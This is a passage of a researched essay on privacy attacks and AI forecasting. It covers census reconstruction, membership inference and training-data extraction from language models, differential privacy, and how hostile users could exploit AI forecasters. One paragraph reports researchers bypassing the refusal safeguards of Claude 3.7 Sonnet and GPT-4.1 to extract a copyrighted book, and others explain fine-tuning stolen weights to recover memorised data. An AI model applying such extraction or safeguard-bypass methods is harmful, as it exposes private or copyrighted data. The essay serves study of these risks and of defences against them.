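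The attacker asks about every possible group and then looks for any list of ones and zeros that agrees with all the answers to within $E$. At least one such list exists, because the true one qualifies. Now take the riders who did visit the clinic but whom the attacker's list marks as absent, and say there are $k$ of them. The true count for that group is $k$, and the list gives 0. The agency's answer was within $E$ of both, so $k$ can't be more than $2E$. The same argument applies to riders whom the list wrongly marks as visitors, so

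$$\text{wrong entries} \le 2E + 2E = 4E.$$

With 1,000 riders and answers off by at most 10, the attacker gets at least 960 riders right. If half the riders had been to the clinic, guessing would get about 500 right.

Asking about every possible group among 1,000 riders would take $2^{1000}$ questions, which is infeasible. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that far fewer questions, about randomly chosen groups, are enough if the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, and later work cut the number to about one question per person. For 1,000 riders, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32. Statisticians are used to errors of that size, since the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses typically varies by about 16 through chance. An agency could therefore publish figures that statisticians would call slightly imprecise and still reveal nearly the whole table. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the textbook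 version, the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which states that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

### The US Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

The US Census Bureau tried this on real data. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which counted 308.7 million people. Many of those statistics were for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The bureau had protected the tables by swapping some households between locations and by grouping people into counts. It considered individual records much riskier, so it released only a 10 percent sample of them, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

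Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild the individual records. In one block in Yankton, South Dakota, they could do it by hand. One table shows that the block's only resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. For bigger blocks, they treated every published count as an equation about the unknown residents and used a program to find a set of people that satisfied all the equations.

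A different program calculated the most that any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible, so the rebuilt records had to be exact copies of the bureau's. An attacker could establish this from the public tables alone. The copies are exact only when ages are grouped into 38 bands, and they match the bureau's records after swapping, which sometimes differ from what people wrote on their forms.

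Critics thought the experiment proved very little. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, examined an earlier version, in which 46.48 percent of the rebuilt people matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They simulated blocks of realistic sizes, drew ages and sexes at random, and found that 52.6 percent of the draws matched somebody on the block. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8 percent of the time. Together, chance would produce a match in

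$$0.526 \times 0.778 \approx 40.9 \text{ percent}$$

of cases, not far below the bureau's figure. They also argued that an intruder couldn't tell which records were right, and that most of the information is easy to find in voter registers and property records.

The 46 percent figure understates the reconstruction's accuracy, because block tables give most adults' ages only in bands. With ages in bands, 91.9 percent of the rebuilt records agree with the original census responses. Abowd and colleagues also object that the critics counted one real person as a match for several invented ones. And an intruder can tell which blocks are reliable by testing which have only one solution.

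The critics have a much stronger case on whether the attack reveals information about named people. Abowd and colleagues linked the rebuilt records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to test whether an attacker could learn a named person's race and ethnicity. They got 68.5 million people right, or 41.2 percent of the links. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each person's block would have been right 45.9 percent of the time. Even with perfectly accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, the attack was right 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the guess.

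Averages like these mostly describe people who resemble their neighbours. The attack did far better than guessing for 3.4 million people who did not share their block's most common race and ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived in a block with a single solution. With accurate names, it linked 2.4 million of them. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it linked, including in tests where the bureau had protected the 2010 data differently.

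| Method | Right about race and ethnicity |
|---|---|
| Attack on the published 2010 tables | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common group | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the groups on the block | 20.2% |
| Attack after swapping half of all homes | 77.9% |
| Attack after adding the noise used for the 2020 census | 21.8% |

An attacker with only the commercial lists would have correctly identified the race and ethnicity of about 560,000 of these people. That is much less alarming than 97 million exact records, but the people affected have the most reason to worry about being singled out. Many would not mind having their race revealed, but Abowd and colleagues point out that the same method could reveal whether someone's child is adopted or whether a household has more people than its lease allows.

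Part of the dispute is about what should count as a leak. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents were White in 2020, so a stranger who guessed that a resident was White would nearly always be right, even if the resident had never filled in the form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that census data is supposed to allow this kind of guess. Abowd and colleagues, on the bureau's side, agree, and count as a leak only what an attacker could not have inferred without the person's own record. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), also from the bureau's side, accepts that rebuilding a table is not in itself a disclosure.

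### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A trained model can leak records too. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether a model's developer trained on it. For the transit model, this usually reveals little because nearly everyone in the city is in the data, but for a model trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, it would in effect reveal that the person has HIV.

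Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, work because a model usually gives slightly higher probabilities to data it was trained on. Since some records are easy to predict anyway, a careful attacker trains a set of similar models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Many earlier studies skipped this step, which takes a lot of computation. Some reported high success, but they had compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text written afterwards, so they may have been detecting when the text was written.

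Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the compute-heavy version of the attack. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a fixed collection of web pages, so they knew which pages each model was trained on. They measured how often the attack ranked a page from the training data above one that wasn't in it, where guessing gets 50 percent. With 128 comparison models and ordinary training, the attack stayed below 70 percent. It scored 69.9 percent on a model with 85 million weights and 55.3 percent on the largest model, which is about the size of the transit agency's.

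The scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size, so they don't show that bigger models are safe. When the team trained a 44-million-weight model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's score rose from 62.0 to 74.4 percent. A transit agency with one fixed table would probably train on it several times. The scores are averages, and pages that a model saw late in training tended to be more exposed.

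### Recovering the training data itself

Extraction, or getting a model to reproduce its training data, is more serious because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. Such attacks were well established by 2024. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers had recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some of them sensitive, and had found that larger models and repeated text made extraction easier.

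More recent studies have recovered whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word when given only its opening words.

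Commercial models have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 by giving each the beginning of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the same Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8 percent of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0 percent. These were the highest percentages, and most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books tested recovered no more than 10 percent.

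Reproducing a text doesn't always prove that a model was trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should also test the model on comparable text it has never seen, because if it reproduces that text just as well, reproducing its training data isn't evidence of memorization. Ruggles and Van Riper made the same objection to the census experiment. The objection is strongest for short or formulaic passages and hardly applies to a whole novel recovered from its first sentence.

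Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a passage and how easily they could extract it, so a developer who tests for one kind of leak still has to test for the other.

Books are also a special case, because a famous novel appears on the web many times. Card 4417's single visit to a dentist appears once in 14.6 billion records, so the transit model is unlikely to reproduce it. But the same card's morning trip from its home stop appears hundreds of times, so the model is most likely to have memorised the rider's routine, which is the information a stalker would want.

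### What a thief learns from a stolen model

A thief who has the trip table can look up any trip, but the 2-gigabyte model can hold only a small part of the table. Even packed into 63 bits a trip, the table takes up

$$\frac{14.6 \times 10^{9} \times 63}{8} \approx 115 \text{ gigabytes,}$$

so the model could store at most about 1.7 percent of the trips in that form, even if it stored nothing else. Regular commutes compress much better, so it can probably reproduce far more of those. For a rider with irregular habits, it would mostly return what is typical of people who board at the same stop.

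The thief also can't easily tell which answers come from a rider's own records. If the model gives card 4417 a 77 percent chance of going to the hospital on Thursday, that might reflect the rider's own visits or the habits of similar riders. A thief who had the table could check which. A model gives no reliable dates, so it would be poor evidence for blackmail about a particular evening. It is better suited to predicting where someone will be next week.

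Stealing the weights still gives a thief much more than an account on the agency's service would, because the thief can see exact probabilities and train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning makes language models more likely to recite memorised text. The models often recited a different passage from the one they were prompted for, probably because they link passages that are similar in theme or style. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant, scored 92.0 on the paper's measure of how much of a book a model can reproduce, with unbroken passages of up to 2,680 words. A thief who had some riders' trips from an old leak might be able to fine-tune the stolen transit model on them and extract other riders' trips. However, these experiments used books, and nobody seems to have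 tried this on travel data.

### Differential privacy

The test that Abowd and colleagues apply to census tables, whether an inference would have been possible without the person's record, is the idea behind differential privacy. Let $M$ be a procedure that publishes answers from a dataset and includes some randomness. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

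$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving stronger protection. At 0.1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so no output can be more than 10.5 percent likelier with a rider's record than without it. If an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rider visited the clinic, no output can raise that estimate above 52.5 percent. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, which is a big advantage over rounding or hiding small numbers.

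The usual way to achieve this for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number $x$ drawn from the distribution

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2b} e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the answer, which is 1 for a count that includes each rider at most once. Adding or removing a rider shifts the distribution by at most 1, which changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most $e^{1/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $b$ is 10 and the standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{2} \times 10 \approx 14$.

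Someone who tries the differencing attack might now get 226 and 203 instead of 212 and 211. The gap between two such answers has a standard deviation of 20, so the noise hides a true difference of one rider. The agency can publish its method and its epsilon, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret.

### Repeated releases

Every further release weakens the protection. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the epsilons add up. If the agency answers the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, each time at 0.1, the total is 10. The guarantee then allows an output to be about 22,000 times likelier with the rider than without, which is hardly a guarantee at all. An attacker who averages the hundred answers also cuts the noise to

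$$\frac{14.1}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 1.4.$$

Averaging a hundred noisy answers would not yet show whether one rider was at the clinic, because the difference between two such averages still has a standard deviation of 2. A few thousand more answers would show it. Basic composition gives the worst-case privacy loss, and more careful accounting puts the total for these hundred releases at about 6.3, if the agency accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. The easy remedy is to draw the noise once, store the noisy answer and give it to everyone who asks.

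Storing answers doesn't protect riders who make the same trip regularly. Suppose the agency publishes a fresh count for the clinic's stop every Thursday at an epsilon of 0.1, which protects any single visit. A rider who went on 100 Thursdays again has a total epsilon of 10. To protect a rider's entire two-year history of 1,460 trips at 0.1, the agency would have to set $\Delta$ to 1,460. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 20,600, more than the hourly passenger count at almost any stop. An agency would have to compromise, such as by protecting one week of travel at a time or including only a few of each rider's trips. Anyone who claims that a dataset has differential privacy should therefore state both the epsilon and what it protects.

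### The cost in accuracy and the American ban on noise

Noise with a standard deviation of 14 distorts small counts far more than large ones. The error is 0.07 percent at an interchange with 20,000 passengers a day and about 7 percent on the clinic's count of 212. A stop with three passengers might show minus nine. If the agency adds up the noisy daily counts for all 8,000 stops, the errors partly cancel, and the total is off by about 1,265 trips out of 20 million.

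The Census Bureau gave up some accuracy to protect privacy in the 2020 census. It left the state totals exact but added differentially private noise to the more detailed figures below them. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that this would make census data much less useful for social and health research.

On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned adding noise to any statistical product at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its policy, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening, such as rounding and wider age groups, the preferred protection and allows suppression (withholding figures) as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The policy applies only to new products, and staff may still use noise in working papers that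 carry a disclaimer. The department argues that noise made the public trust the figures less. This argument has some merit, since a town whose published population is visibly wrong has good reason to complain.

But the 2010 tables already grouped people's ages at block level and used swapping, and Abowd and colleagues still rebuilt 97 million records from them. Without swapping, the bureau would have to publish far less detail to give the same protection. Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, said that the 2030 figures for drawing voting districts "will have to be completely redesigned", according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report. Salil Vadhan, who advised the bureau on differential privacy, said in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that coarsening and suppression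 "can often be reverse engineered and undone". Both men helped to build or defend the system that the order abolishes, but the fact that hidden cells in a table can be recovered by subtraction supports Vadhan's point. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing one tool does not change the trade-off between detail and privacy.

The most visible effect so far has been delay. The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of incomes, commutes and schooling, came out six weeks late in October, and its next release has no date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The bureau plans to show trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and a new administration could reverse the order before that census takes place.

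### What noise leaves visible

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy. The training program limits how far any one rider's trips can shift the weights and adds noise to each adjustment, which weakens both membership inference and extraction. For the transit model, strong protection of each rider's whole history would also remove its main ability, which is predicting individual riders' trips. Predicting that the holder of card 4417 will go to the hospital on Thursday depends on that card's own history. The protected model could only predict what riders in general do from that stop, which would be enough for a transit planner but would not help a stalker track someone.

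Differential privacy is designed to preserve population patterns, so the published counts might be as useful to a hostile forecaster as to the planner. If a foreign government were watching the agency's counts for signs of a military build-up, and 3,000 extra people travelled to a garrison stop one weekend, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would not hide them. The counts could also show which depots are emptying before a strike, or how many people obey a curfew. These inferences do not violate differential privacy, because they reveal nothing about any particular rider.

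Small groups fall in between. If the invented agency had 371 police passes, like those in the Myki release, and published noisy counts by card type, each officer would be well hidden at an epsilon of 0.1. But if 60 of them used a stop one morning where five was normal, the increase would be nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise. To hide all 371 acting together at the same epsilon, the agency would need noise with a standard deviation of more than 5,000, which would make the counts useless at most stops. The agency would do better not to publish counts by card type.

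## What AI forecasting systems can do, and what a hostile user would gain

The fictional transit agency's published passenger counts could help someone judge whether its workers will strike, but only when combined with union statements, local news and the history of earlier disputes. An AI forecasting system can read all of that in minutes instead of the days a person would need, and it works equally well for the union, a newspaper, a hedge fund or a foreign intelligence service.

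### From a question to a probability

The system needs a question with a clear rule for deciding the answer. "Will there be trouble on the buses?" has no such rule, so a user might instead ask, "Will the drivers' union stop work for at least 24 hours before 1 March, according to the city's transport department?" Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from an AI research group, describes a tool that would turn a loose question into several precise ones, forecast each, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user meant.

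In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried a system from the start-up FutureSearch and described it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. He asked for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (separate model runs, each doing part of the research) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave an answer of 7 percent, with reasons and 212 sources, for $8. A system from a rival start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster, one of a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records, said 5 to 10 percent. Nobody will know who was right until 2040, and forecasters who read the same material will tend to agree even when they are wrong.

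The main advantage of AI forecasting systems is that they read quickly. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model does in half an hour work that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's system went through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels.

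The system must turn this evidence into a probability. Good forecasters start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, and then adjust it. Many systems give all the evidence to a language model and ask it for a probability. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model judge one piece of evidence at a time for how well it fits each possible outcome, and a formula calculates the probability from those judgments.

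Suppose that transit unions in similar cities have reached this stage of a pay dispute 20 times and struck 4 times. The base rate is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Then the members vote to allow a strike, which is three times as common in disputes that end in a strike as in those that don't. Later the agency improves its offer, which is half as common in disputes that end in a strike. The new odds are

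$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{8},$$

or a probability of 27 percent. If the system read about the vote in a second newspaper and multiplied by three again, it would get odds of 9 to 8, or 53 percent, from the same facts. Chen and colleagues therefore group evidence that comes from one source and keep a single item from each group. Their method beat asking a model to read everything at once on most measures, with the same evidence.

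Any single run of a model can go wrong, so builders combine several. The British start-up Cassi has a model break the question into smaller ones, search for news and discard what is old or irrelevant. Several models then forecast, and another reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments for people and AI systems, has published a synthesis of its results, *AI forecasting in 2026*. It recommends pooling three to seven runs from different companies' models, then correcting the result based on past errors. For example, if events that a system rated at 80 percent happened 90 percent of the time, the correction raises its future forecasts in that range. On yes-or-no questions, this correction improved the AI systems' average Brier score by 0.016.

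Someone who always says 50 percent has a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.25, whatever happens. The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero when a forecaster reports the true chance. No forecaster can reduce the second term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70 percent chance.

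Developers can test a forecasting system without waiting for events to unfold by giving it a snapshot of old news and asking about something that has since happened. As an article in Hindustan Times explains, they can wipe the bot's memory, change its instructions and run the same questions again as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. But the answer can leak into the test, because the model may have learned the outcome in training or a search may return a page from after the event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how both problems undermined claims in 2024 that AI had nearly caught up with superforecasters. Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work. The Metaculus synthesis cites an experiment in which Brier scores under pretended ignorance differed by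 52 percent from those under real ignorance. Questions about events whose outcomes nobody can yet know are a much safer test.

### How accurate the systems are

The best-known test of that kind is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). About half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The others come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

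On the scale described in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always said 50 percent would score 50. When Harford wrote, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models just over 61. Someone who gave 68.9 percent to each of a list of events that all happened would also score 68.9, with a Brier score of 0.097. The best forecasters, human or AI, are therefore much better than guessing but far from perfect.

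FRI admits that the comparison has a serious flaw. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today, so FRI has to estimate how hard the two sets are, and the estimate gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024, although teams do better, and had little chance to update their forecasts. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an obvious interest in the comparison.

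Metaculus avoids the problem by putting the same new questions to ten professional forecasters and to its best bots. It pools each side into a team and compares them. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
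|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to tell from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, though luck plays a larger part in individual rankings. Metaculus used only 99 shared questions in the spring, and the uncertainty ran from -4.87 to +2.37, so a modest lead for either side could have gone unnoticed, but not a difference as large as the one in 2025.

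On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and luck matters in any one season. The winning bot's creator, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. An attacker at OC2, the second-lowest level on RAND's scale, could afford to build such a bot and so has little need to steal a forecasting system, at least while the best ones are only this good.

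### Making money from forecasts

One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, the sixth-best return in the site's history. FutureSearch made 6 percent there on a $100,000 real-money portfolio between June and September. The first result is an extreme case, and people whose bots lost everything don't get written about.

There is also evidence that the systems add little to market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price for each market question, so an entrant can score well by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests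 at the usual 5 percent level would make about 26 forecasters look skilled by luck. Good Judgment describes a similar check by the Financial Times on US interest-rate decisions, in which the AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices.

Both findings can be true because markets differ. Thousands of professionals watch interest rates, while a bet on an obscure election may attract a few hobbyists. A person could spend hours finding a mispriced bet and earn only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected, but a bot can check hundreds of such markets every week. The Kalshi winner told Alexander he couldn't do it again because his AI had taken most of the easy money and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

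### Long horizons and conditional questions

The Metaculus Cup covers four months, but many of the events that governments and companies most want to forecast are years away. Nobody has had a competent AI forecaster for long enough to test it that far ahead. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the British start-up Mantic, thinks people still do better than AI over such periods. Forecasts also rely on past cases, and Forethought points out that some of the most important questions, such as those about progress in AI, have the fewest. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

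AI systems' weakness on conditional questions matters more to anyone choosing between plans. These questions ask how likely one thing is if another happens, such as a strike if the agency makes a late pay offer. A November post on Astral Codex Ten, based on conversations with FRI's researchers, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. Cassi is more confident and says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Within a few months, FRI expects to have a better measurement of how AI systems do on these questions.

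Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Imagine 100 past disputes, half bitter and half mild:

| | Strikes after a late pay offer | Strikes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter disputes | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Mild disputes | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All disputes | 21 of 50 (42%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A late offer made a strike less likely in both kinds of dispute. But strikes were more common after late offers overall, because agencies mostly make such offers when a dispute has turned bitter. An agency that asked only "how likely is a strike if we make an offer?" would find that strikes are more common after offers, and might withhold its offer.

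The remedy is to compare cases that differ only in the factor being studied. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations to forecast, which is impractical for people but takes a machine fairly little compute. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. FRI is trying to measure that with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

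### What a hostile user would gain

Forethought worries about two kinds of misuse. One is scheming, in which people use the tools to devise plans that benefit them at everyone else's expense. The other is the rich getting richer. If forecasts keep improving with the computing power spent on them, those who can afford the most computing power will have the best forecasts, and could use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else.

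The simplest gain is from trading. Suppose that a contract paying $1 if the transit workers strike costs 40 cents, and a forecasting system correctly puts the chance at 55 percent. The expected profit is

$$0.55 \times \$1 - \$0.40 = \$0.15$$

per contract, or 37.5 percent of the stake. There is nothing hostile about that, and hedge funds are among the quickest buyers of such forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon and leave ordinary bettors without a chance. That is a loss for the bettors, but hardly a security problem.

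Trading becomes misuse when the trader has stolen information or can influence the event. Someone with a copy of an agency's private messages might know that it will reject a union's demands tomorrow. The forecasting system would estimate how much that changes the odds of a strike and which fuel, taxi or retail shares would move, so the thief would no longer need a trader's expertise to profit. Others may try to change the outcome of an event they have already bet on. Alexander mentions bettors who threatened journalists into suppressing information that would have made them lose their bets.

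A state may gain more from better timing than from trading. Suppose a government wants to seize a disputed island in the coming year, in the week when its neighbour's allies are least likely to respond. Asking an AI system about each of the 52 weeks would cost $416 at $8 a question. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for one forecast and take a week, so the same 52 questions could cost over $520,000. The government could also ask the system again every morning, and a sudden change in the answer might be worth investigating even if the probability was rough. It would not have to explain its interest to a human forecaster, who might refuse the work or tell somebody.

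States can already pay for good analysts, so the saving matters more to smaller groups. A gang that had broken into the agency's network would want to know when the city would be most willing to pay a ransom, and the week before a strike deadline is a likely time. A fairly ordinary forecast would be enough, and the gang would not need to be right every time. Public access to such forecasts is also widening. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a new Metaculus tool that will forecast almost any question a user types in.

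For most decisions, planners want to know what would change the outcome as well as how likely it is. Forethought's scenario-planning tool would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with a language model playing each of the main people involved. It would report how often each outcome occurred and where a small change could change the result. This would be useful to a mayor trying to avert a drivers' strike, and equally useful to someone trying to provoke one, who would want to know which leaked memo or false rumour would most anger the drivers.

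Such a tool would be much less reliable than its figures suggest. If one plan succeeds in 55 percent of 400 simulations and another in 50 percent, the difference could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 3.5 points. Running 1,600 simulations of each plan would halve that error, but it wouldn't correct the results if the model was wrong about how union leaders think. Forethought accepts that users can't check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. The trouble AI systems have with conditional questions applies here too. For now, a hostile planner would mostly get a longer list of ideas with unreliable scores.

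Someone could also try to change the forecasts that other people rely on. Lee and colleagues list malicious attacks on forecasting systems and self-fulfilling predictions among the field's unsolved problems. Some systems use market prices, so a person who bought a few thousand dollars' worth of contracts in a market with little trading could raise the price and perhaps the AI forecasts with it. If newspapers then reported that AI forecasts put the chance of a strike at 80 percent, the union might find it easier to call one. This would work best on minor questions with few other sources of information. On a well-covered question, better-informed traders would profit by betting against the manipulator.

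### Does more computing power buy better forecasts?

So far, spending more per question has improved forecasts, up to a point. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, prize-winning bots typically used about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 spent around $1.40 a question, and the lower half of the winners around 50 cents. Builders who spent more may also have been more careful, so spending may not explain all of the difference in results.

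Simple pooling has a limit that arithmetic can show. Suppose that half of a model's squared error is the same in every run, because every run reads the same misleading news, and the other half varies from run to run. If one run has an error of 1, the average of $k$ runs has an error of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{k}.$$

Four runs reduce the error to 0.625, and a hundred reduce it to 0.505. Going from four runs to a hundred therefore multiplies the cost by 25 but removes only a fifth of the remaining error. Adding weaker forecasters can make a team's forecasts worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored -12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots alone.

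Other uses of computing power, such as deeper research on each question, may work better than averaging, but their returns are hard to judge from outside. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight on AI agents reported what the systems cost to run. But a rich user can always buy forecasts on more questions. A million dollars would pay for 125,000 forecasts at $8 each, enough to cover every listed company, election and border dispute and pick out the few cases where the forecast differs most from everyone else's opinion. Forethought's fear about the rich getting richer seems more plausible if their advantage comes from buying many forecasts than if it comes from a single superb forecast that only a billionaire can afford.

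A private dataset may give a larger advantage than computing power. Mantic already feeds its AI specialised paywalled data that the standard models can't easily access. A hostile user could do the same with stolen data. With the transit agency's trip records from the last fortnight, they could see from staff passes that drivers were gathering at the union hall before any newspaper wrote about a strike.

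### The Uyghur travel proposal

The clearest evidence that governments want prediction for repression involves predictions about individuals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) described accounts the company had banned. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. Another banned user wanted project plans and publicity material for a program, supposedly for a government client, that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content.

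The case shows less than its title suggests. The user asked ChatGPT for help with a document, not for help building anything. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any Chinese agency has used such a tool. It describes its findings as a limited snapshot of individual users, with no sign of large-scale use by institutions. The case does show that somebody, probably working for the state, thought a warning system of this kind was worth proposing. The proposal depended on combining two sets of records, one of which, bookings, is much like the transit agency's trip records. The system might not have needed much AI, since a program that matched names on two lists could produce most of the warnings.

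The proposal also didn't define "high-risk". Every forecasting question needs such a definition, and without one, no event could prove a warning wrong. A strike forecast is recorded and scored, but if a flagged traveller did nothing, an official could always conclude that the warning had worked. A state could run such a system for years without discovering that it was useless, and the people it flagged would still suffer.

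There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using an AI event forecaster to cause harm, though the record is short because the systems only caught up with professional forecasters during 2026. The trading profits took money from other bettors, but within the rules. Harm would also be hard to trace. A student and a general could ask the same question about whether allies will respond to a blockade, and neither would normally publish the answer. Still, people who sell these systems commonly worry about harm. Veselovsky told AFP that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better ones.

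### How much better can forecasts get?

If the systems stay at roughly today's level, a hostile user gets faster and cheaper forecasts but little that a team of experts couldn't supply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the systems to stay near that level. In a passage Alexander quotes in his July post, they argue that much forecasting error is irreducible because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

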